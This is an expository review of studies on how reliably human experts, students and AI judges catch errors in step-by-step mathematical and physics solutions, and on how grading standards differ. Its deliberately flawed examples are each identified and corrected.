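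A likely reason graders miss slips is that they have to redo a calculation to be sure of it, and checking that the result looks reasonable is quicker. AI judges show an extreme version of the same weakness. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), researchers changed a number in the middle of a solution but kept the correct final answer. Three AI judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, the same rates as for the originals. When the researchers changed only the final number, acceptance fell to 18%, 34% and 71%. No one seems to have published the same experiment with people.

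### False but plausible claims

Some false statements closely resemble true ones. Zheng and colleagues include a solution to the problem of finding a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but then wrongly states that cos θ = cos (180° − θ) and gets 28 instead of 152.

A grader may miss the error in a step that claims cos(180° − x) = cos x. The identity is true for sines, but for cosines it needs a minus sign. A grader could find the mistake by testing x = 60°, since cos 60° is 0.5 and cos 120° is −0.5, but someone who half-remembers the identity may see no reason to test it.

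On PRMBench, the volunteers scored 82.1 on statements that GPT-4o had subtly altered and 86.1 on confident false statements. The subtle alterations were expected to be harder, but the gap is too small to mean much, given how the researchers divided the work.

Medicine provides stronger evidence that experts accept plausible falsehoods. Recchia and colleagues had clinicians evaluate GPT-4's explained answers to 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that 80% were answered wrongly. The clinicians could search the internet but didn't have the answer key, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. On the 222 questions with the most reliable keys, clinicians in the single-clinician baseline accepted about 56% of the 160 wrong answers and rejected about 8% of the 62 right ones.

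The clinicians judged whole answers, not steps, and the questions were unusually difficult. Their own answers matched the key only 51% to 59% of the time. People who would have made the same mistake are unlikely to notice it in a model's explanation. Part of the mismatch may also reflect national differences, because most of the clinicians were trained in British practice and the questions came from American exams.

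### Theorems used outside their conditions

A grader who checks only the calculations in a solution will miss an error that comes from using a theorem when its conditions don't hold. Suppose a solution uses l'Hôpital's rule to find the limit of (x + 1)/(x + 2) as x approaches 0. It replaces the numerator and denominator with their derivatives and gets 1/1, or 1. The derivatives are correct, but the rule requires both parts to approach zero or both to become infinite. Here they approach 1 and 2, so the limit is 1/2.

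Researchers in mathematics education have studied a closely related oversight. A reader of a proof has to check both the statements and the warrant, the unstated rule that leads from one statement to the next. Alcock and Weber (2005), in *Proof Validation in Real Analysis*, asked 13 undergraduates to judge an argument that √n tends to infinity because it keeps increasing. The premise and conclusion are true, but the warrant is false, since the sequence 1 − 1/n also keeps increasing but never exceeds 1.

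Only six of the 13 students rejected the argument, and only two of those had a legitimate mathematical reason. More students saw the problem once the interviewer drew their attention to it, which suggests that many could assess the warrant but didn't think to look for one. The study was small and tested students rather than trained graders, so it is more useful for understanding how such misses happen than for estimating how often they do.

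### Omitted cases and circular arguments

An omitted case is hard to notice because every line on the page may be true. Suppose a problem asks for all integers x for which (x − 3)^(x + 1) = 1. A solver might write that any nonzero number to the power 0 is 1, set x + 1 = 0 and answer x = −1. This value works, since (−4)⁰ = 1, but the answer omits x = 4, which works because 1 to any power is 1.

To catch an omitted case, the grader has to think of something the solution never mentions, which means doing part of the problem independently. It is also unclear which step to flag. The volunteers scored 81.6 on the PRMBench set with missing conditions or premises, but that set also covers other errors, and there seems to be no separate human rate for omitted cases.

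Circular arguments can also consist entirely of true statements. A solution may argue that (sin x)/x approaches 1 as x approaches 0 because the derivative of sin x at 0 is cos 0, or 1. But that derivative is by definition the limit of (sin x)/x, so the argument assumes its conclusion. A grader can notice this only by asking how the derivative was established. In a long solution, the assumption and the conclusion may be many steps apart.

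PRMBench defines circularity, in its "non-circular logic" set, as a form of redundancy in which the reasoning returns to an earlier step and then carries on to the result. That is closer to repetition than to assuming the conclusion, so the human score of 81.7 is weak evidence of how often people miss a proof that assumes its conclusion.

### Flawed solutions with correct answers

Errors are probably hardest to find when the final answer is correct, because the answer gives no sign of a mistake. In some of these solutions, the effects of an error cancel out. Yeadon and colleagues describe a physics solution that inserts the same unwanted factor into two sums. The factor is always 1 or −1. Combining the sums multiplies the factor by itself, which gives 1, so the final expression is correct.

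ProcessBench graders found a wrong step in some solutions with correct final answers, from 3.5% of them on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These shares may be too low, because solutions whose flaws every grader missed count as correct and discarded solutions are not included. They may also be too high, because the rules treated a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, and more lenient graders would have passed some of the solutions counted as flawed.

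Yeadon and colleagues found 24 flawed traces with correct answers. The lead author had to adjudicate 16 of these (67%), compared with 26 (12%) of the other 213 traces. The 24 may be an undercount, because Yeadon and colleagues had access to the reference answers when they built their labels. They acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors easier to miss in traces with correct answers.

In most of the 24 traces, the error didn't affect the main argument. Eight errors were in exploratory passages or were repaired before the end. In one of these, the model wrongly stated that a quantity was 1, then calculated it correctly several steps later. Seven errors were in side remarks that the answer didn't need, and seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that didn't change the requested result.

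Only two traces reached the correct answer without a valid argument. In one, part of the question asked whether the frequency of a vibration in a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered that it falls, but the reason it gave was that the amplitude decreases.

A grader who reads for the main argument could therefore approve 22 of the 24 traces without being careless. Some projects explicitly allow this. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), annotators looked for flawed solutions with correct answers but could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

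Results from eight AI monitors, tested on the same 24 traces without the reference answer, may indicate which of these errors are easiest to overlook. On average, the monitors flagged about 45% of the traces with repaired errors or false side remarks, and 57% of those with harmless calculation errors. They flagged the two traces with invalid main arguments 88% of the time, but two traces are too few for a reliable rate. Yeadon and colleagues do not give comparable figures for people.

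Evidence about people comes from programming. Recchia and colleagues showed programmers explanations of why a piece of code did or did not solve a problem. When an explanation reached the wrong verdict, people in the human baseline identified the same flaw as the reference annotation 59.6% of the time. They did so 26.4% of the time when a faulty explanation reached the right verdict.

Recchia and colleagues inspected typical failures and concluded that both people and models often missed subtle errors in these explanations. They also point out that experts may have disagreed about what was wrong, so the other 73.6% may not all be misses.

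### Correct steps that graders reject

Researchers have studied false alarms less than misses. The experts in law, Lojban and surgery flagged between 1% and 9% of correct sentences. No published study seems to sort people's false alarms by cause, so the following explanations are plausible but not based on measurements.

A grader may reject a valid method because it is unfamiliar. In the problem about Alice and Bob's coloured balls, most people would count the 30 possible outcomes. A shorter solution uses the fact that Bob's bag holds six balls after Alice's move, two of them in the colour she gave him, so the probability is 2/6. A grader who expects the count may think a step is missing.

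The last set in PRMBench, which consists of different correct solutions to the same problems, gives a rough idea of how often people reject correct steps. People scored 96.2 on it, which means they rejected 3.8% of the steps if the score is plain accuracy, or about 7% if it is the F1 score for correct steps. Both figures come from only 50 solutions.

Skipped algebra can have a similar effect. A solution may go directly from x² − 6x + 2 = 0 to (x − 3)² = 7. The step is correct, since adding 7 to both sides gives x² − 6x + 9 = 7, but a reader who doesn't see this may think the 7 is unjustified. Whether flagging the step is a false alarm depends partly on the grading instructions. PRM800K labelers could reject a step that was too hard to verify, whereas Yeadon and colleagues told annotators not to count an omitted derivation as an error.

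Graders can also mistake unusual notation or clumsy wording for errors. Some textbooks write the open interval between 0 and 1 as ]0, 1[, which looks like a misprint to readers who know it as (0, 1). A grade-school solution in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* contains the statement that a pink frog "is a green toad". The intended meaning is that the two animals weigh the same, and the calculation is correct. The contractors had instructions to be lenient about language, but a grader without them might reasonably mark the sentence as false.

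In the study's main experiment, contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Their accuracy fell noticeably on solutions from a model trained only to get correct answers, whose writing became increasingly unclear. The published accuracy figures combine misses and false alarms, so we can't tell how many correct solutions the contractors rejected because the writing was hard to follow.

Researchers could measure human graders' false alarms by checking whether each step in a sample of flagged steps is really wrong. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports such a check for an automatic grader, covering the first flagged step in each of 90 solutions with correct answers. Some of the flags were on correct reasoning, on assumptions, or on text that was not part of the reasoning.

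### When errors are rare

Graders may be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered pictures for a particular type of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

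The analogy is limited, because searching a picture takes seconds and depends on recognising an object, while grading a step may take minutes of reasoning. But errors can also be rare in grading. Among the ProcessBench solutions that reached the correct answer to a GSM8K problem, about one in 29 was flawed, or one first error in roughly 150 steps. Someone who graded only such solutions would read a lot of correct work between errors and might start to skim.

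The medical part of FindTheFlaws provides some evidence that graders' expectations affect their judgments. For the first 149 questions, the clinicians didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions on which GPT-4 did badly. Before the remaining 170, the researchers told them that only 20% of the model's answers were correct. One clinician, who answered all the questions, then agreed with the model less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the answer key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%).

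The nine clinicians who shared the second set of evaluations hardly changed, agreeing with the model 53.7% of the time before the warning and 54.1% after it. The questions also differed between the two periods, so the first clinician's improvement may not be entirely due to the warning.

Most of the available error rates for human graders come from material in which errors are common. Nearly half of the legal sentences with a clear label were flawed, and eight of the nine PRMBench sets consist of solutions with planted flaws. People searching pictures miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of people grading reasoning, these studies underestimate the share of errors a grader would miss in work that is mostly correct.

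## When competent graders disagree about what counts as an error

Two graders can understand a step the same way and still label it differently. Suppose a solution states without proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. This is true, because n³ − n is the product of three consecutive whole numbers, at least one of which is even and one of which is a multiple of 3. A grader who calls the statement false has made a mistake and should withdraw the label after seeing this argument. Another grader may know the statement is true but reject the step because the solution doesn't prove it, while a colleague with a lower standard of justification could reasonably accept it.

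Better training or more careful reading can reduce mistakes, but disputes over the standard persist until someone decides what the label should mean. Error rates measured against gold labels include both mistakes and differences in standard, because a grader whose standard differs from the researchers' counts as inaccurate.

### Five recurring disputes

Even written rules differ on whether missing justification, as in the n³ − n example, is an error. The *Hard2Verify* instructions count an unfounded logical leap as an error and accept the use of a theorem only if its conditions hold and the solution applies its conclusion properly. Yeadon and colleagues use more lenient rules, which accept a plausible claim without justification. But if a model skips a derivation and reaches a false result, they count that result as an error.

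Graders also disagree about how to grade a step that follows validly from an earlier wrong result. In an example from the *Hard2Verify* instructions, one step states that 1 + 1 = 3 and the next adds 5 to get 8. The second calculation is valid, and some teachers would give it marks for "error carried forward". The instructions forbid this because a competition solution must be entirely correct to earn full marks.

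Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, treat such steps differently in REVEAL, a dataset of graded answers to questions that need several facts or inferences. They define no label for a logical step that follows a logical error, but they count a sound inference from a wrong fact as correct logic. For example, if an answer gives a wrong figure that makes the population of Texas larger than California's, the conclusion that Texas has more people passes the logic check, and the wrong figure fails a separate check of the facts.

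A step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. For example, a solution to a question about the area of a triangle might correctly calculate the perimeter and never use it. Neither Yeadon and colleagues nor Jacovi and colleagues treat this as an error. OpenAI's labelers could call such a step neutral, while some of the gold labels in PRMBench mark true but unhelpful steps as wrong.

Sometimes the problem is ambiguous. One physics question used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. Solving it required assuming a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. A grader who follows the reference answer would mark a step that assumes 1 million as wrong, while another grader could accept it as reasonable. Yeadon and colleagues removed this question, along with ten others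 that were ambiguous or otherwise defective, from the 90 intended for their main study.

The last dispute concerns false claims that a model makes while exploring and then drops. Suppose a model working on an equation expands (x + 2)² as x² + 4, gets stuck, and then solves the equation correctly by another method. The expansion is false, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement when Yeadon and colleagues discussed their pilot, so they settled on a rule. A model may try an approach, such as conservation of energy, and abandon it without committing an error, but any false claim it makes along the way counts as an error, including applying the approach incorrectly.

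This choice greatly affects the measured error rate, so a rate reported without its grading rule could easily mislead readers about how reliable the models were. Of the physics traces with correct answers, 15.6% contained a false step. If the rules excused errors that were exploratory or that the model later repaired, the rate would fall to 10.4%, assuming those traces contained no other errors. Excusing false side remarks as well would lower it to 5.8%. Only 1.3% of the traces had an error that left the answer without a valid argument.

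### One solution under two sets of rules

The table shows how the written rules most naturally apply to a short solution to this problem: "The postage for a letter, in pence, is the largest amount that cannot be made up exactly from 5p and 7p stamps. How much does it cost to post six letters?"

| Step | What the solution states | *Hard2Verify* | Yeadon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23p cannot be made, because removing 0, 1, 2 or 3 sevens leaves 23, 16, 9 or 2, and none of these is a multiple of 5. | Correct | No error |
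| 2 | 23 is a prime number. | Correct | No error |
| 3 | Every amount above 23p can be made. | Incorrect | No error |
| 4 | The postage for one letter is therefore 23p. | Incorrect | No error |
| 5 | Six letters cost 6 × 23 = 128p. | Incorrect | First error |
| 6 | That is £1.28. | Incorrect | None, because only the first error counts |

Step 3 is true but unsupported. A short proof would show that every amount from 24p to 28p can be made, and that adding 5p stamps gives every larger amount. Under the stricter rules, step 3 is an error because it lacks this proof, and step 4 is an error because it depends on step 3. Under the more lenient rules, the first error is the multiplication in step 5, where the correct product is 138.

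If the multiplication in the solution had been correct, the difference would be even greater. Yeadon and colleagues would count a correct answer with no errors, while four of the six steps would still be incorrect under the *Hard2Verify* rules. A PRM trained on the first set of labels would learn to reward a solution that the second set penalises.

The strict rules still require some judgement. A specialist may recognise step 3 as a case of a well-known theorem, which gives the largest impossible amount as 5 × 7 − 5 − 7 = 23 because 5 and 7 have no common factor. The solution doesn't cite the theorem, and graders could disagree about whether it has to. The *Hard2Verify* instructions also allow some omitted work. If a step says a second case follows by a similar argument to the first, annotators may accept it, but only after checking that the argument works for the second case.

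Written conventions can settle which step to mark as wrong, even when the choice is somewhat arbitrary. When a proof omits a whole case, no single line contains the mistake, so under the *Hard2Verify* instructions annotators mark the conclusion. If only an intermediate result depends on the missing case, they mark the step that states that result and any later steps that rely on it.

Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example solution that misreads a height of R as 2R in step 2, then makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2, because annotators must find the earliest false claim, not the most damaging one. The researchers chose this definition because annotators would otherwise also have to decide which error caused the wrong answer, and that judgment is less reliable.

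Counts of wrong steps also depend on these conventions. *Hard2Verify* contains 780 incorrect steps, and its published accuracy rates imply that 158 of its 200 solutions are flawed, an average of about five incorrect steps per flawed solution. Some of these steps are marked incorrect only because they build on an earlier mistake, so 780 is not the number of separate mistakes.

### Disputed steps in REVEAL

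Jacovi and colleagues tried to make grading easier by dividing it into separate tasks. In one, annotators judged whether each step was relevant, whether it stated a fact or drew an inference, and whether any inference was logically correct. In another, annotators compared factual claims with Wikipedia paragraphs. Five people annotated each item in each task, except for a small share that the researchers labelled themselves.

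Agreement was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for logic and 0.49 for attribution (the match between a claim and the evidence). The researchers set aside 224 of 1,226 answers (18%) because each had at least one step on which fewer than three annotators chose the same label.

Only 52 of about 1,550 logic steps (3%) and 199 of about 2,460 attribution steps (8%) did not get three matching labels. Alpha can still be low, partly because a 3–2 split counts as a majority. Annotators would also often agree by chance, because 87.5% of the logic steps in the main dataset were correct.

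The researchers examined each disputed step and the annotators' comments, then listed possible causes of the disagreement. The table includes every cause they assigned to at least 5% of the disputed steps of either type. A step can have several causes.

| Possible cause of disagreement | Attribution steps | Logic steps |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation or change of units that is hard to verify | – | 42.3% |
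| An unclear reference or standard of comparison | 12.6% | 30.8% |
| An invalid inference in an earlier step | 0.5% | 28.9% |
| A dispute about relevance | – | 23.1% |
| General knowledge that only some annotators applied | 25.6% | 15.4% |
| Specialised knowledge | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| The definition of the rating categories | 23.6% | – |
| An approximation stated too precisely | 13.1% | – |
| A single value chosen from an average or range | 10.1% | – |
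| Inconsistent dates or times | 9.6% | 1.9% |

These causes include both mistakes and disputes over the standard. An annotator who can't verify a change of units may simply get it wrong. The rules determine how a rating category is defined and, largely, how to treat a step that follows an invalid inference. Unclear references come from the answer itself. One answer claimed that Jonathan Nolan directed "Westworld", which could refer to a film or a television series. The evidence described the series, for which Nolan directed only the pilot.

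Some of the disagreement probably also arose because annotators classified the steps differently. When five people choose between "correct" and "incorrect", at least three always agree, so most of the 52 disputed logic steps must have lacked a correctness label from some annotators, perhaps because they saw the step as a factual claim and not an inference.

Jacovi and colleagues suspect that clearer instructions and annotators who know the subject better would remove some of these disagreements. That seems likely for disagreements about specialised knowledge and category definitions. It is less likely for those about unclear references, since an annotator who knows both the film and the series still has to guess which one the model meant.

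### Experts with different standards of proof

Experts can still disagree about the standard. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three people with long experience of grading graduate mathematics evaluated proofs that five language models wrote for 11 graph theory problems. The experts had reference solutions and didn't know which model had written each proof. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because there were only 55 proofs for each of two ways of prompting the models.

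The scoring method may also have contributed to the disagreement. Each expert gave a proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and later converted the scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect. Two experts who saw the same flaw and both gave the proof 0.5 could still reach opposite verdicts.

When experts agree that a proof is wrong, they may describe the error differently. Nader and colleagues asked them to choose among four types:

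- an invented or misstated theorem or definition
- the right method with an error in carrying it out
- the wrong method
- an incomplete argument

These types overlap. If a proof by cases omits one case, an expert could call the proof incomplete or call the omission an error in carrying out the right method. On a problem about graph connectivity, the experts mainly used these two labels, while an AI judge mostly used the second.

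This is weak evidence of how often experts differ, because Nader and colleagues report no agreement rate for error types. They combine the labels for all five models, so some of the variety comes from models making different mistakes. They note that at least two experts usually identified the same error type. The clearest conflict was between people and the AI judge. For a problem about even cycles, two experts found that models had invented or misstated a theorem, while the judge classified the same answers as using the wrong method.

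*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) sets out two standards for grading the same university-level proofs. The course-specific standard follows textbook definitions and penalises using advanced theorems without deriving them. The expert standard lets a proof omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. The human graders used only the expert standard, so the study can't show how much their scores would change under the course-specific one.

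People and AI judges seem to apply the same written standard differently. In complex analysis, the AI judges DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to steps in routine calculations that the experts accepted without a written derivation. The experts still often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a model skipped the central part of a proof or assumed without justification that something was finite.

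The rating scale itself can create disagreements. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared three AI judges with human graders on 1,000 olympiad proofs. All three judges passed 45 proofs that the human had failed. In 32 of these, the human had given 4 or 5 points out of 7, just below the pass mark of 6. The judges' instructions allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that found a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6. People face a similar choice when they must label an incomplete step either correct or incorrect.

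Grayzel then had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-grade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier scores. It agreed with the human in 22 cases and the judges in 18. Its explanations usually focused on one narrow question, such as whether an olympiad proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. More mathematical skill can't settle that question, because the answer depends on the competition's rules.

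The best-known study of how mathematicians differ is *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013). In it, 109 research mathematicians judged whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The argument starts from the formula for the integral of xᵏ, which fails at k = −1, and lets k approach −1 to show that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm. The result is true, but the argument exchanges the limit and the integral without justifying that step.

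Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians judged the proof valid, and the rest invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Inglis and colleagues then showed those who had accepted the proof a reason that others had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. If they had just overlooked the gap, more would probably have changed their verdict. The researchers concluded that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

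One reply is that mathematicians agree more when they know the context. A lecturer may require a first-year student to justify exchanging a limit and an integral, but accept the step from a colleague without justification. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On Mathematicians' Disagreements on What Constitutes a Proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement that those using standard methods were proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they considered both unusual and thought their verdicts depended on context.

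This reply limits how far the 2013 result generalises, since disagreement about one argument doesn't show how often mathematicians disagree about ordinary proofs. But agreement on ordinary proofs doesn't show that context would have settled the dispute about the calculus argument. Instructions for step grading should therefore specify the intended reader and what that reader can take for granted. Graders who have to guess will probably follow the habits of their own field.

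### Telling a mistake from a different standard

A grader's written justification is often enough to tell whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from a stricter standard. Suppose a grader rejects the claim that n³ − n is divisible by 6 and writes that it fails for n = 3. The grader has made a mistake, because 3³ − 3 = 24, which is divisible by 6. If the grader writes instead that the solution gives no proof, they are applying a stricter standard, though the label would be the same.

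REVEAL includes each annotator's justification for every label. Jacovi and colleagues used these justifications to monitor the work, give feedback and investigate disputed steps. But a justification is imperfect evidence of why a grader chose a label, because the grader may reject a step on a vague suspicion and think of a respectable reason afterwards.

Researchers can also show each grader the other's reason and ask for a new label. Graders who overlooked something will usually change their label, but those who apply a different standard have no reason to. The mathematicians who kept accepting the calculus proof may have been applying a different standard, though they may also have been stubborn.

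A more quantitative test is to have the same person grade the same steps again after enough time to forget the first labels. A grader with a consistent standard should give the same label both times unless one was a careless slip, since a slip is unlikely to recur on the same step. How often graders contradict themselves therefore indicates how much disagreement between graders could come from slips.

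Suppose that each grader has a settled view of every step and occasionally departs from it by accident, at the same rate for both graders and independently each time. Let s be the share of steps on which a grader's two labels differ, and D the share on which two graders differ. If d is the share on which their settled views conflict, then:

D = s + d × (1 − 2s), so d = (D − s) ÷ (1 − 2s)

Take two graders who disagree on 100 of 500 steps, so D is 20%. When they grade the steps again, each changes 30 labels, so s is 6%. The formula gives d = 0.14 ÷ 0.88, or about 16%. The graders' settled views therefore conflict on roughly 80 of the 500 steps, and accidental slips can't account for most of the disagreement. (These figures are for illustration.)

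A grader may label a step the same way twice because of a misconception, such as belief in a false trigonometric identity, rather than a legitimate standard. Repeated grading separates accidental slips from stable differences, but graders must also justify their labels to show which of those differences are misconceptions and which are standards. If graders remember their first labels, s will be too low and the formula will overstate the stable differences. Step-grading projects rarely report repeated grading, so it is hard to say how much of the published disagreement comes from slips.

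### One standard or a spread of labels

The usual remedy is to write a stricter rule and have someone settle the remaining disputes. A benchmark needs a single answer to score a model against, and a detailed rule makes it possible to explain each label. A strict rule may also simplify grading, because annotators who must record every error, however minor, don't have to decide which ones matter.

Developing such a rule takes several attempts. For *Hard2Verify*, the researchers first labelled three solutions themselves, then reviewed samples with the annotators and revised the instructions over several rounds. They kept spot-checking the work while the annotators labelled the full set.

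However, a rule can make labels consistent without making them suitable for every purpose. Counting step 3 of the postage solution as wrong makes sense if the model is supposed to write complete proofs, but less sense if the developer only wants to know whether the model asserts falsehoods. Adjudication also turns one person's standard into the gold label. In the physics study, the lead author decided the labels for most of the flawed traces with correct answers, so those labels depend heavily on one reading of the rules.

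The alternative is to keep every annotator's label. Jacovi and colleagues published all five labels for each item, with the justifications and an anonymous identifier for each annotator. Other researchers can therefore see a 3–2 split that a majority label would hide, check whether one annotator is consistently stricter than the rest, or train a model on the distribution of labels. Jacovi and colleagues still used single labels to test AI systems, but only on the 82% of answers without a low-agreement step.

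Agreement among annotators may also help interpret a model's score. Yeadon and colleagues found that AI monitors without the reference answer identified the exact first error in 26% of flawed traces. The rate was 38% on the 19 traces where the physicists' choice, the AI debate's choice and the final label were all the same step. Some of the apparent failures on the other traces may therefore reflect debatable labels. But errors that graders agree on are probably also easier to find, so we can't tell from this comparison how many failures are due to the labels.

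Collecting several labels for each step takes a lot of time. In REVEAL, annotating a step took five to ten minutes. If that was the time for one annotator, five people would need a combined two to four hours or so for a five-step answer. The spread of labels is also hard to interpret without justifications, because two careless annotators can produce the same 3–2 split as two strict ones.

A compromise is to record why each step fails and choose the standard later. In the postage solution, graders could label step 3 "true but unsupported", step 5 "false", and steps 4 and 6 "dependent on an earlier step". A researcher could then reconstruct the labels under either set of rules without regrading the solution. This is probably the better choice when several projects will use the same data.

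Extra categories help only if graders can apply them consistently. Nearly a quarter of the disputed attribution steps in REVEAL involved the definitions of the rating categories. Yeadon and colleagues dropped error types after their pilot. A few categories tied to known disputes, such as missing justification and dependence on an earlier error, are more likely to work than a detailed classification of every way a step can go wrong.

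## Generalist annotators compared with domain experts

Graders can follow a written rule to reject steps that misuse a theorem only if they know what the theorem requires. In the best direct comparison, students and mathematicians judged the same six short proofs. Students accepted clearly flawed proofs about half the time, while mathematicians never did. When the faults were debatable, the two groups accepted the proofs about equally often. There seems to be no such comparison for solutions written by language models, so the case for paying experts to grade them rests partly on inference.

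### What a grader has to know

A careful reader can catch some errors from the text of the solution alone, such as a claim that 17 × 6 is 112, or a solution that finds x = 4 and then uses x = 5. Catching other errors requires knowledge that isn't on the page. For example, a grader who doesn't know when l'Hôpital's rule applies can't tell that a solution has misused it.

A grader may also need to know what a sound approach looks like. If a car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, a solution might average the two speeds and give 45 km/h. The arithmetic is right, but the car spends twice as long at the slower speed, so its average speed is 40 km/h.

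Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, describe three things a reader must do to check a line of a proof: decide whether it needs a justification, work out which unstated rule the writer had in mind, and judge whether that rule is valid. Subject knowledge clearly helps a reader identify and judge the rule, but whether the reader looks for one at all may depend more on habit.

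### Undergraduates who had to reconsider

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates taking their first course on writing proofs. Each judged four short arguments for the same true statement, that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. Earlier students had written the arguments for a take-home test, and only one of the four was a valid proof.

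The students read the arguments twice and usually gave a verdict at the beginning and end of each reading, which produced 32 verdicts at each point:

| Verdict | First reading, beginning | First reading, end | Second reading, beginning | Second reading, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 15 | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| Wrong | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Unsure | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The share of right verdicts rose from 47% to 81%, but most of the gain came from students who had been undecided. Wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six, and the interviewer did not accept "unsure" as a final answer. A fairer starting point for judging the improvement is about 61%, the share of all verdicts that would have been right if the students had guessed in the nine cases where they were undecided at first.

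We can't tell how much of the improvement came from reflection alone. The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked questions and explained conventions, though she never revealed whether an argument was valid. The study had no comparison group of students who only reread the arguments.

The students noticed errors in single lines more readily than faults in the structure of an argument. One argument proves the converse of the statement, assuming that n is a multiple of 3 and showing that n² is too. Only two students rejected it at first, and one who accepted it said she could see it better than the others. By the end, seven had rejected it.

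Only two students explained that this argument proved the converse, and they were also the only two who had proved the original statement themselves at the start of the interview. This suggests that solving a problem first helps a grader, but it can also mislead. One of the two misread a different argument, apparently because it reminded her of her own false start.

Students said they checked every step when reading proofs and made sure everything had support, but these descriptions were a poor guide to their accuracy. Asking prospective graders about their methods would therefore reveal little about how accurately they grade.

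### Students and mathematicians on the same proofs

Inglis and Alcock reused these four arguments and added two more. They gave all six to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University, with no time limit.

| Argument | Students who accepted it | Mathematicians who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Confused cases and faulty algebra | 9 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Proof of the converse | 11 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
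| False claim about prime factors | 8 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Valid but awkwardly written proof | 11 of 18 | 7 of 12 |
| Main step without a justification | 4 of 18 | 5 of 12 |
| Calculus argument with a debatable limit | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |

The arguments in the top three rows contain clear mistakes. Students accepted them in 28 of 54 verdicts (52%), while mathematicians rejected them in all 36 of theirs. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave the same three arguments to eight mathematicians at an American university, who also rejected them every time. If the mathematicians' combined 60 verdicts are independent, their true miss rate on arguments like these is probably below about 5%.

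Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why the students missed errors. One flawed argument claims that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. A first-year student could check this in seconds, but would have to think of testing the claim. Another flawed argument proves the converse of the intended statement, which a reader can spot just by comparing the two.

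On the other three arguments, the students' acceptance rate was 48% and the mathematicians' was 50%. Selden and Selden considered the awkwardly written proof valid and the one with the unjustified step invalid. If their verdicts on these two arguments were used as gold labels, the students would score 69% and the mathematicians 58%. This doesn't mean that the students were better at mathematics, since one mathematician rejected the valid proof because its parts were in the wrong order and poorly explained. The calculus argument also closely resembles the one that divided the 109 mathematicians surveyed by Inglis and colleagues. Experts can therefore look less accurate than novices when researchers test graders against debatable labels.

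A degree in the subject may not be enough to match the mathematicians' results. Weber summarises an earlier study in which many of the 16 highly qualified high-school teachers were willing to accept flawed arguments as proofs.

### What the eye movements showed

Inglis and Alcock recorded where people looked on the screen. Total reading time did not differ significantly between the groups, so the mathematicians' better results probably didn't come from spending longer. Students spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on formulae over the six proofs, but the mathematicians spent more time on the words, which contain most of the logical connections.

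Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, as one would expect from readers trying to work out how one line follows from another.

The researchers tested this explanation on the proof with the false claim about primes. They counted how often a reader looked at a line, went back to the one before and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a line needed a justification than where it didn't, and students 5.0 more times. But the proof has six places where a line needs a justification and two where it doesn't, so part of the gap between the groups may simply be due to mathematicians making more eye movements. Eye movements also can't show why someone looked back, or whether students would catch more errors if they read the same way.

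### Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared graders much closer in expertise. It used 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question in a mid-semester assignment for an undergraduate computer science course. One of three graduate assistants and one of three undergraduate assistants graded each answer. They rated the quality of the solution and the quality of the writing separately for each of the question's five linked parts.

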